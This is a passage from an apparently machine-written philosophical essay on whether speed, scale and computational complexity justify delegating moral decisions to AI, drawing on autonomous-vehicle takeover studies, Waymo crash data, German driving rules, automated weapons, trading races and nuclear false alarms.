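# Speed, Magnitude and Computational Complexity as Reasons to Delegate Moral Decisions to AI

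## What it means to hand a moral decision to a machine

Automated systems now make many decisions that affect people's safety, health and fair treatment. Software in a self-driving car chooses the maneuver in an emergency, advertising systems choose who sees which message, and matching programs pair kidney donors with patients. People who defend this practice often point to human limits. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person, some are too numerous for any staff to handle, and some require a computation that no person can carry out. The research literature calls these reasons speed, magnitude and computational complexity.

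The plainest case is a self-driving car. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, imagines an accident that happens directly in front of one. The car can brake hard, at some risk to the people inside, or swerve, at the risk of hitting a car in the next lane. Passing control to an occupant who has not been watching the road would do little good, because the car has to respond almost at once. Whatever the car does will put more of the risk on some people than on others. The case raises the question of whether a machine should make such a choice if no person can make it well.

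### Moral decisions and delegation

A moral decision is a choice that trades off people's welfare, rights or fair treatment, whether or not anybody involved thinks of it as moral. For example, an engineer who makes a car's brakes less sensitive, so that they stop reacting to plastic bags, also changes how much risk pedestrians bear. A moral decision can also involve only one person's interests. In one of Conitzer's examples, a system that proposes treatment for a single patient has to weigh that patient's pain against the chance of survival. This broad definition covers a good deal of routine software. A narrower one, limited to recognized dilemmas, would leave out most of advertising and much of medicine.

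Delegating a moral decision means letting a system settle a particular case, such as how to treat one patient or what one car should do, without a person choosing the outcome. People may still have written the rules, picked the training data and decided to switch the system on.

Delegation in this sense does not require a machine that reasons about ethics. Much of the philosophical debate concerns "artificial moral agents", machines that make moral judgments of their own. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between two kinds of machine. A cash machine that always dispenses the right amount behaves honestly because its programmers built it that way; it contains no representation of honesty. A more sophisticated machine would hold explicit ethical principles and apply them to new situations. Either kind can settle a moral decision, so a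 hospital could delegate such a decision to a spreadsheet.

### Moral setting and moral role

A machine can also work amid life-and-death events without making a moral decision. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) distinguishes being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role, in reply to researchers who held that robots would inevitably need moral reasoning once they entered hospitals and armies. A therapy dog in a care home, for example, moves among frail people whom it could hurt. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

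Their machine example is Corti, software that monitors emergency phone calls for patterns of speech and breathing associated with a heart attack. Corti passes its finding to the operator, who decides what to do. Although a life may be at stake, they hold that the operator keeps the moral role and all of the responsibility.

Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Susan and Michael Anderson accepted the distinction but found the phrase "moral role" ambiguous, because a machine might make and act on ethical decisions while lacking whatever makes people responsible for theirs. They had a point, because Adam Poulsen, in the same article, describes the therapy dog as having a moral role, which reverses the original meaning.

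Fabio Fossa's reply is the most useful of the set because it supplies a test. Fossa suggests asking whether a person needs moral agency to carry out the task. If so, automating the whole task hands over a moral role, whatever the designers intended. Driving is such a task. So is answering emergency calls, but Corti only helps the operators who do it. If a city replaced its operators with software, the moral role would pass to the software. Fossa adds that people always decide at the outset whether to automate, and that it would be naïve to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

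### Degrees of delegation

Between a machine that only listens and a machine that runs the whole service lie several intermediate arrangements. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded them on a ten-level scale, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints and criticizes. For moral decisions four degrees matter most:

- The system advises, and a person chooses.
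- The system acts after approval: it proposes one action and carries it out only if a person agrees.
- The system acts under a veto: it announces an action and goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time.
- The system acts alone. It may or may not tell anyone afterwards.

Delegation begins when a machine no longer needs a person's approval to act and the person can only veto its choice. If the person does nothing, the choice stands. How much control the veto gives depends on the time allowed for it, and if that time is shorter than human reaction time, the system is in effect acting alone.

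Two common phrases partly describe how much a person leaves to a machine. According to the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a system with a "human in the loop" cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. A system with a "human on the loop" can normally finish a task by itself, while a person watches and may step in.

Critics have found a single scale too crude. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four stages separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Corti would score high on the first two and low on the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and a developer can require even a very capable system to consult its user before every step. Anyone who wants a machine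 to act alone therefore needs a reason besides its capability.

A machine's advice can have little effect on the decisions people make, as it did in Copenhagen. In 2018 BloombergQuint's *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* reported that the city had begun a randomized trial of Corti's software on live emergency calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) presented the results of a trial of a call-listening model at the city's emergency service. When the model's estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest passed a preset threshold, dispatchers saw an alert on a random half of the calls, and they were free to ignore it. They recognized 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model by itself recognized more arrests than the dispatchers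 did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 an AI system called Corti has prompted the fire department's dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line, where the usual standards for ambulance response times do not apply. The department says dispatchers keep "ultimate authority", and it does not penalize those who ignore a prompt. Even so, diversions to the nurse line rose by 32%. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of those callers would have been sent there anyway, and the department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. But the rise is consistent with the suspicion that a system at the lowest degree of delegation can change who gets an ambulance.

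By September 2026 the city council was looking into the prompts, and councilmember Rob Saka told KIRO 7 (*'Humans must be in the loop'*, 2026) that humans must stay in the loop from end to end, though by the formal definition they already were. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) later described a 2019 memo warning of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, which the department had not addressed before it used the software on live calls. A dispatcher's right to overrule a prompt is a weak safeguard against such bias, because a pattern across thousands of calls is hard to see in any one of them.

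### Where the three grounds come from

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studies how to build public moral judgments into the software that matches living kidney donors with patients. Its introduction gives three possible reasons to leave moral decisions to computers. A decision may come too quickly to involve a person, as when a self-driving car has a split second to decide whom to hit. Each decision may be too insignificant to bother a person with, although all of them together matter a great deal, as with online advertisements. Or the moral decision may be hard to separate from a computation that apparently exceeds human abilities, as in kidney exchange.

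The labels come from a conference poster by Freedman and colleagues for the same project. Under the heading "Why let AI make moral decisions?" it lists speed, magnitude and computational complexity, illustrated by autonomous vehicles, advertising and kidney exchanges. The paragraph briefly explains why the researchers' problem is worth studying, but neither it nor the poster fully defends letting AI make moral decisions.

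Conitzer, one of those researchers, returned to the list in 2024 and discussed it at greater length, under the names speed, scale and complex optimization. The only substantive change to these three reasons is that speed now includes decisions that people have time to make but not to make well, so it applies to many more cases than the split-second crash. Conitzer also adds four reasons: machines may predict consequences better than people do, a fixed system can be more transparent and harder to bribe, people judge badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved, and automation saves money.

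Conitzer warns that automation is not necessarily a good idea just because a reason on the list applies, and says the list should be useful even to an opponent who only wants to understand why others go ahead. Machine ethicists had already given similar reasons. Ben Byford, in a contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, cites the speed of decisions and the amount of data. Formosa and Ryan would let machines make moral judgments where passing them to people is impossible, too slow or too inefficient.

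### The argument in four premises

To get from "a person cannot do this" to "a machine should", one needs more than the three grounds supply by themselves. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. *Need.* Someone or something must make the decision.
2. *Human limit.* People cannot make it well under the conditions in which it arises.
3. *Machine ability.* The system can make it well enough under those conditions.
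4. *No alternative.* Nobody can acceptably remove the conditions that defeat people.

Therefore people should let the system settle the decision.

Speed, magnitude and computational complexity are three versions of the premise about human limits, and the argument's other premises change with each. For the self-driving car, the limit is reaction time. Once the accident has happened, a decision is clearly needed, so the argument depends on whether anyone had to put the car in that position. Conitzer mentions the obvious reply, that perhaps there should be no self-driving cars at all, and sets it aside as a separate discussion. Although it is separate, the argument cannot reach its conclusion without it.

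A person could judge any single advertisement well, and probably better than the software, but there are too many for people to review. The need to delegate is easier to question here, since a company that cannot review its sensitive advertisements could show fewer of them. In kidney exchange, a committee has the time and willingness to deliberate, but there are too many possible combinations of donors and patients for any committee to search. More staff would not help much, because the matching problem itself is hard.

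In every case, delegation requires separate evidence that the machine can decide well. A driver's failure to react in time is not evidence that the software would react wisely, and Conitzer concedes that moral reasoning has no broadly accepted mathematical framework like those for logic or probability. Still, the premise doesn't require perfection. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people already delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial advisor who charges fees they would rather not pay. Being willing to delegate *any* decision is far more demanding, because it requires total trust in the agent's beliefs where values agree, and near-perfect agreement where they differ. The four premises concern one kind of decision at a time, so they can hold for emergency braking and fail for medical triage.

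### Human limits and moral superiority

An older and bolder argument for moral machines is that they would be better than people. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, as few humans do. In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that humans are hardwired for immorality and proposed that they leave the planet to their machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a more limited claim, that robots in war would not rape or pillage.

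The argument from human limits does not depend on any of this. Its premise is only that the person in the car does not have an hour to think, even if someone who did might choose better than any software. If the driver had ample time, or the advertising company had a reviewer for every advertisement, the argument from human limits would no longer apply, while Gips's claim would be just as strong or weak as before. The two arguments can be hard to separate in practice. Formosa and Ryan defend the claim that machines are better than us by pointing to a car that has time to weigh moral considerations in a crash where a human driver would act on instinct. That is an argument from speed, and it gives no reason to prefer the machine when a person has time to think.

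The strength of the objections also depends on the reason for delegating. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that calling machines morally superior to people presupposes a known standard of moral truth, and that good moral judgment may require emotions that machines lack. A defender of emergency braking by software can accept much of this and still argue that no person could brake in time. Their worry about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills through lack of practice, is harder to dismiss, because people who stop making a kind of decision lose the practice whatever their reason for stopping.

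## Speed: decisions that leave a person no time

Speed is the simplest of the three grounds because we can measure how quickly people make decisions. Conitzer's example of a self-driving car with an accident directly ahead seems to meet all four premises. The car will hit the wreck if it neither brakes nor swerves, no occupant can choose well in the second or two available, software can respond much sooner, and nobody can slow events down to a human pace. If all four premises hold, the software should make the decision.

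Ben Byford, a technologist who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, defends this reasoning in Poulsen et al. He argues that people driving cars, trading stocks or flying drones cannot react fast enough to make anything like a considered decision. He cites Noah Goodall's warning that expecting people to stay alert throughout a ride may be too optimistic, and concludes that it may be safer never to return control to the occupant of a self-driving car, or at least never at short notice.

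In the same article, Fabio Fossa considers a car that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral judgment. Such a car would lose much of its appeal, since its purpose is to free people from driving. Freezing would also be a choice, because a car that stops in its lane endangers the people behind it. Fossa would rather build moral constraints into the car than ban the technology or ignore the moral side of driving.

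### Seconds and meters

At 50 km/h, a common speed limit in towns, a car covers 13.9 meters every second. The distance it travels before braking begins is its speed multiplied by the reaction delay. Braking then takes a further *v*²/2*a* meters, where *v* is the speed and *a* the rate of deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 meters per second squared, adds roughly 14 meters whether a person or a computer is driving. The table applies this to a wreck that appears 30 meters ahead, with round figures for the delays.

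| Who responds | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.2 s | 3 m | 17 m | Stops 13 m short |
| Alert driver | 1.5 s | 21 m | 35 m | Hits the wreck at about 29 km/h |
| Occupant who has to take over | 5 s | 69 m | 83 m | Hits the wreck at 50 km/h |

The car reaches the wreck after 2.2 seconds, before the occupant in the table's last row can brake. An alert driver still hits the wreck, but with much less force. People who have stopped watching the road because the car was driving therefore do worst in this comparison, and this is the situation Conitzer and Byford describe.

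These figures cover only braking. Swerving also requires guessing what the car in the next lane will do, and a computer can guess wrong even if it is fast.

### How long drivers need to regain control

The five seconds in the table are a warning time that a designer might allow, but most people make some response sooner. Researchers usually measure "takeover time" from the moment the car asks for help, or the hazard appears, to the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The average takeover time across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds. It fell to 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, but a car at 50 km/h still travels 31 meters in that time. Holding a phone or another device added about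 1.3 seconds.

Ordinary drivers may be slower than those averages. Participants who had already taken over once in an experiment responded a second faster the next time, whereas the owner of a reliable car might face an emergency only once in several years. But Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. The most likely explanation is that the test drivers were watching the road, as their job required. If so, the figure is a better estimate for alert drivers than for people who are reading.

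Without time pressure, drivers take much longer to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the automation, and then to resume control when prompted. The readers were slower and varied more. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so a car that allows only for the average driver leaves slower ones too little time. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Neville Stanton urged designers to accommodate the whole range instead of the average.

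Drivers also take much longer to regain full control than to first touch the brake or wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analyzed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers steered more steadily after the predictable handovers, but after both kinds they needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize the car's position in its lane.

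The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. The table's last row uses the shortest of those recommendations, 5 seconds. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Together, the experiments strongly support the premise about human limits when a hazard appears suddenly and the driver has stopped paying attention, but they support it poorly when the car can detect the hazard well in advance. At 50 km/h, a lane closure half a kilometer ahead leaves the driver 36 seconds, and if the car can safely pull over and wait, there is no deadline. Speed alone therefore doesn't justify Byford's advice never to hand back control.

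### Whether the car decides anything moral

Suppose the software in Conitzer's car estimates that braking has a 20% chance of injuring its passenger, and that swerving has a 12% chance of injuring the driver in the next lane. Suppose too that the injuries would be equally serious. If the software counts both people equally, it swerves. If its designers have told it to count harm to people outside the car double, on the ground that they never chose to ride in a driverless vehicle, swerving scores 24 against 20 and the car brakes. In general it swerves only if

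*w* × 12 < 20,

where *w* is the weight on people outside the car, so any weight above about 1.67 reverses the choice. The software produces the 20 and the 12 in an instant. A person may have settled *w* months earlier, in an office.

On one view, which Alejandro Rosas takes in Poulsen and colleagues, people make the moral decision before the car leaves the factory. For crash dilemmas, Rosas would have the law constrain the programming, so that the car only works out the facts and follows the rule programmed for them. The car would need no moral principles, and the designer would be responsible if it got the facts wrong. People would still be delegating to the car, but only the reasoning about facts, not the choice of values.

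Byford objects that a system with only safety rules may do nothing when it meets an ambiguous situation, or one that its programmers never considered. A crash in San Francisco in 2023 shows that acting can be worse. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her with it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name it as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programs. Pulling over after a collision is a sensible rule, but it was a terrible one with a person under the car. The case gives little support to the argument from speed, however, because there was time to consult a person once the car had stopped.

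Machine learning weakens Rosas's position in another way. Conitzer thinks AI systems may learn moral decision making best from examples of human decisions. A developer who trains a car this way chooses the examples but may never write down a value for *w*. The car will still behave as though it had one, and engineers might discover that value only by testing. It is then hard to say that anybody made the moral decision in advance.

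Germany has tried to settle as much as possible in advance. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, cars should accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It wanted designers to make abrupt emergency handovers to the driver practically unnecessary, which fits the evidence on takeover times.

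A 2021 amendment to the German Road Traffic Act put the core of this into law for driverless vehicles. Their accident-avoidance systems must be designed to prevent and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and give no weight to personal characteristics when the alternatives all endanger lives. These requirements rule out some considerations but don't specify whom the car should put at risk. The commission had added that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice the uninvolved. A pedestrian on the sidewalk is uninvolved, but the driver in the next lane in Conitzer's example has also brought a car onto the road. Lawyers could argue for a week about whether that driver counts as uninvolved, but the software has to treat the driver one way or the other.

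The commission accepted that a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgment afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and the commission doubted that it could become a general rule for software.

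We forgive the driver partly because there was no time to think, but the people who write or approve the software have plenty of time and so lack that excuse. Speed is a good reason to let a machine find the facts and apply a standard within a fraction of a second, but not to let it set the standard or to choose the standard in a hurry. Where people can state the standard beforehand, Rosas is largely right about who makes the moral decision, and control over that standard is a form of advance oversight. Byford's point holds for cases the standard doesn't cover, and the Cruise crash suggests that these can include serious harm.

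### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

Many engineers find the discussion overblown because cars so seldom have to choose whom to hit. Crash records are consistent with that. Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They reviewed federal reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, 736 crashes on public roads remained. None killed anyone, and they judged only 22% serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police. Even in many of the serious crashes, the automated car was hit from behind and would have had no choice to make.

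The usual reply is that dramatic dilemmas distract from ordinary driving, which distributes risk all the time. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room and move closer to oncoming traffic, or stay in its lane and pass the cyclist closely. It can slow down beside parked cars in case a child runs out, or drive at the speed limit and save its passengers time. Suppose that passing half a meter closer raises the chance of hitting a cyclist by one in a million. Nobody would worry about that risk in a single pass, but over ten million passes, cars would hit ten more cyclists on average.

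I think the reply is correct about the ethics of driving and makes the objection from rarity much less important. It gives less support to the argument from speed, because engineers and regulators can debate passing distances for as long as they want, run tests and publish the result. The car needs speed only to apply the chosen distance on a particular street. Everyday risks therefore make driving software more of a moral matter, but they also give people more opportunity to decide how it should behave.

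### The safety record in 2026

None of this would matter much if the cars crashed more often than people do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the mileage researchers need to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. It also reports a 95% lower rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death. In September 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

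The human rate is an estimate. Waymo starts from police records, leaves out freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought never to report. The last step raises the human rate. Without it, the rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the correction cannot account for most of the gap.

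An independent study by Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the sample was only 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, and the results differed by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

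The finding most relevant to the argument from speed concerns rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car that reacts quickly and keeps its distance can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over the driver behind. The reductions were also uneven in Waymo's own data, where injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, but by 48% for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Even if nobody chose this pattern, it shows that changing who drives changes how much risk different people on the road bear.

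Some critics doubt that the comparison shows much about the driving software. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old vehicles and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking. This is a serious objection to the argument from speed, because emergency braking can act in the last second while a person drives the rest of the time. If it provides most of the benefit, speed justifies delegating the last second and little else. How much it provides cannot be determined from the published totals, since software also avoids crashes by not drinking, texting or falling asleep.

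There is still little evidence on deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to analyze fatal crashes separately. American traffic produces a little over one death per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes one death in federal reports for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road, and died after another car struck him and drove off.

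On the premise about machine ability, this is strong evidence that Waymo's system is much better than the average driver at avoiding injuries on the city streets where it operates. It meets the German commission's condition for licensing automated cars, that they cause less harm than human drivers. The evidence does not extend to other companies, most of which publish no mileage. It also provides almost no information about how well a car chooses between people when it cannot avoid a crash, because the data record who was hurt but not whom the car could have hurt instead. This gap may not matter to someone who cares mainly about the number of injuries, since a car that prevents most crashes also prevents most dilemmas. But for anyone who thinks it matters how the car distributes the remaining risk, there is still no evidence that it does so fairly.

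### Harm that nobody can review first

Conitzer warns that when a decision happens too fast for a person to review, there is no inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be. People can investigate a car's swerve only after it happens. They have more opportunity to check decisions delegated because of magnitude or computational complexity. They can inspect a sample of a million advertising decisions, and a hospital committee can compare a computer's transplant plan with its own before any surgeon operates.

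The argument from speed sets no limit on the harm a delegated decision can do. In traffic, there are some physical limits, since one car at 50 km/h can injure only so many people. But Infobae reports that Waymo's fleet has about 4,000 vehicles, and a fault in their shared software could cause a second crash before investigators understood the first. Conitzer's other examples are cybersecurity and cyberwarfare, where a wrong decision can spread from one network to another with no similar physical limit to slow it.

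## Whether the time pressure is given or made

The worry about machines too fast to correct predates self-driving cars. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people's slowness could nullify their control over machines, as when a driver hits a wall before reacting to the sight of it. Cybernetics grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft cannon, according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*.

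To stop a machine that is going wrong, people have to find out in time as well as react quickly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If a machine's action is too fast and final for anyone to interrupt, people need to oversee it in advance, by making sure they have given it the right purpose.

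In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that open as computers speed up. The "cybernetic gap" is between how fast a process runs and how fast it can be controlled. The "ethical gap" is between the speed of computation and the speed of human life, which makes it hard to set the machine's goals properly. Faster machines can narrow the cybernetic gap by controlling other machines, but deliberating about goals still takes as long as before.

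People can also close either gap by slowing the process down. The argument from speed depends on the premise that nobody can acceptably do so.

### Where deadlines come from

Some deadlines are set by physics, and nobody can extend them. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking arrives, and an airbag's control unit must decide whether to deploy it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Other deadlines come from a rival who will win if you take longer, from the design of an institution, or from an employer who does not want to pay for more staff. Asking who could grant more time, and what they would lose by doing so, helps to tell these apart.

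Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that acceleration is not inevitable because people largely control how fast their technologies work. Waiting can also improve a decision. A message that looks like a death threat may turn out, a few posts later, to be a joke between friends about a surprise party, and software that classifies it immediately lacks that context. Susser adopts the phrase "desirable inefficiencies" for delays that designers build in deliberately.

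Most real deadlines have mixed origins. A missile flies as fast as physics allows, but somebody chose to fire it.

### When an attacker sets the pace

Missile defense is the best case for delegation, because the captain cannot slow the missile and losing the ship is not an acceptable alternative. A warship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the water until it comes over the horizon, which is about 28 km away for an antenna 20 meters above the sea and a missile at 5 meters. A missile flying at 300 meters per second then arrives in 92 seconds, and one flying at 800 meters per second in 35. In that time the crew has to detect and identify it, choose a weapon and fire, preferably with time for a second shot, and several missiles may arrive together. Since about 1980 navies have used guns such as the American Phalanx, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles without a person's approval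 for each burst.

People do badly under this kind of pressure. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. But the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of gunboats, so its captain had helped create the emergency.

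Software makes mistakes of this kind too. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Automatic defense is therefore easiest to justify where commanders limit its use in advance, for instance by switching it on only when they expect an attack and by keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area. Commanders usually have time to plan such limits.

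Computer networks can leave even less time. In January 2003 the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Only software could have cut off infected machines at that pace. Cutting one off can do harm, since it may belong to a hospital, but an engineer can reconnect it. The worm's speed is a much weaker reason to automate retaliation, because a counterattack doesn't have to happen within those ten minutes. The defender may also have misidentified the attacker, and the damage may fall on a third party.

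Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before Slammer appeared. Administrators could do nothing during the ten minutes in which the worm spread, but they could have protected their servers by installing the fix beforehand.

### How rivals create the pressure for each other

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether to require human approval for every strike on the other's forces or let software strike without it. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

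| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A and B both keep human approval, both have time to catch false alarms. If only A automates, A can strike first in a crisis but risks its own software starting a war, while B may lose its forces before it can respond. If both automate, neither gains an advantage, and a mistake on either side can escalate before anyone understands it.

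A does best to keep human approval if B does (4 against 3), and to automate if B automates (2 against 1). B is in the same position. Each side's reason to automate therefore comes entirely from the other side's automation, or from the fear of it. If A believes that B will keep human approval with probability *p*, A expects

4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from keeping it, and

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from automating.

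Keeping human approval is better only if *p* is above one half. A state that estimates *p* at 60% will keep it. If a rumor or a test flight lowers that estimate to 40%, the state will automate, and its rival then has good reason to follow. Officials on both sides can truthfully say that the other leaves them no choice, although both states would have been better off if both had kept human approval.

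The situation is worse if striking first is worth more. If each 3 in the table were a 5, automating would score one point higher than human approval whatever the other side did. Reassurance would no longer help, and the two states would need an agreement that penalized cheating by more than one point.

Nobody knows which version better describes today's armies. Commanders do value speed. O'Connor reports that in March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". PBS reported a joint statement in which the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a race toward autonomy in weapons is "already well underway".

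Armies also automate for reasons other than speed. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war for the last 500 meters of their approach. At 100 km/h that stretch takes 18 seconds, long enough for a pilot to steer or turn away. The main problem is that jamming cuts the radio link, so a faster pilot would not help. The enemy creates this pressure too, but slowing down would not remove it.

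### Races on the stock market

Financial markets have the best-documented speed race. Sandberg describes a "fastest takes all" contest in which being quick matters more than being good, and cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted a commemoration of the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and oil prices jumped because traders took it for news and checking would have taken too long. Once the price was moving, trading on the movement made sense whether or not the report was true.

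The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that market rules produce the race for speed among traders. Exchanges handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, so whoever reacts first to a public price change can trade at the old price with anyone who has not yet updated an offer. The economists studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. When one price moved before the other, the chance to profit lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Investment in faster cables and computers had raised the speed a trader needed to capture the profit, but the profit from each chance hardly changed.

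They proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which would happen one time in a thousand. If news arrived earlier in the interval, both could respond, and they would have to compete by offering a better price.

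This would remove most of the reward for speed, but a tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to decide anything, so ending the race between machines wouldn't by itself return the decision to people. Reform is also risky for any single exchange, because exchanges compete for business. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020.

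Even very short pauses can help in an emergency. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The two federal market regulators traced the start to an investment fund's program for selling about $4.1 billion of index futures, which paced its sales by trading volume without regard to price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and prompted the program to sell more. Then the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

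Meanwhile, some shares had sold for a penny. The exchanges later canceled trades made at prices more than 60% away from pre-crash levels, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the pre-crash price had to take the loss. Choosing who should pay for the machines' error was a moral decision, and people made it afterwards, without hurry.

Regulators soon introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Sandberg doubts that such circuit breakers are enough, because they respond only to events somebody has described in advance and can give a false sense of security about everything else. They can also trip too often. On August 24, 2015, the new rules halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and some traders complained that the halts made related investments harder to price. Still, the exchange needed to pause trading for only five seconds in 2010, so it is difficult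 to argue that nobody could have slowed the market.

### Minutes of nuclear warning

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of a nuclear missile from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because the system was new, a real attack would presumably have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as rocket flames.

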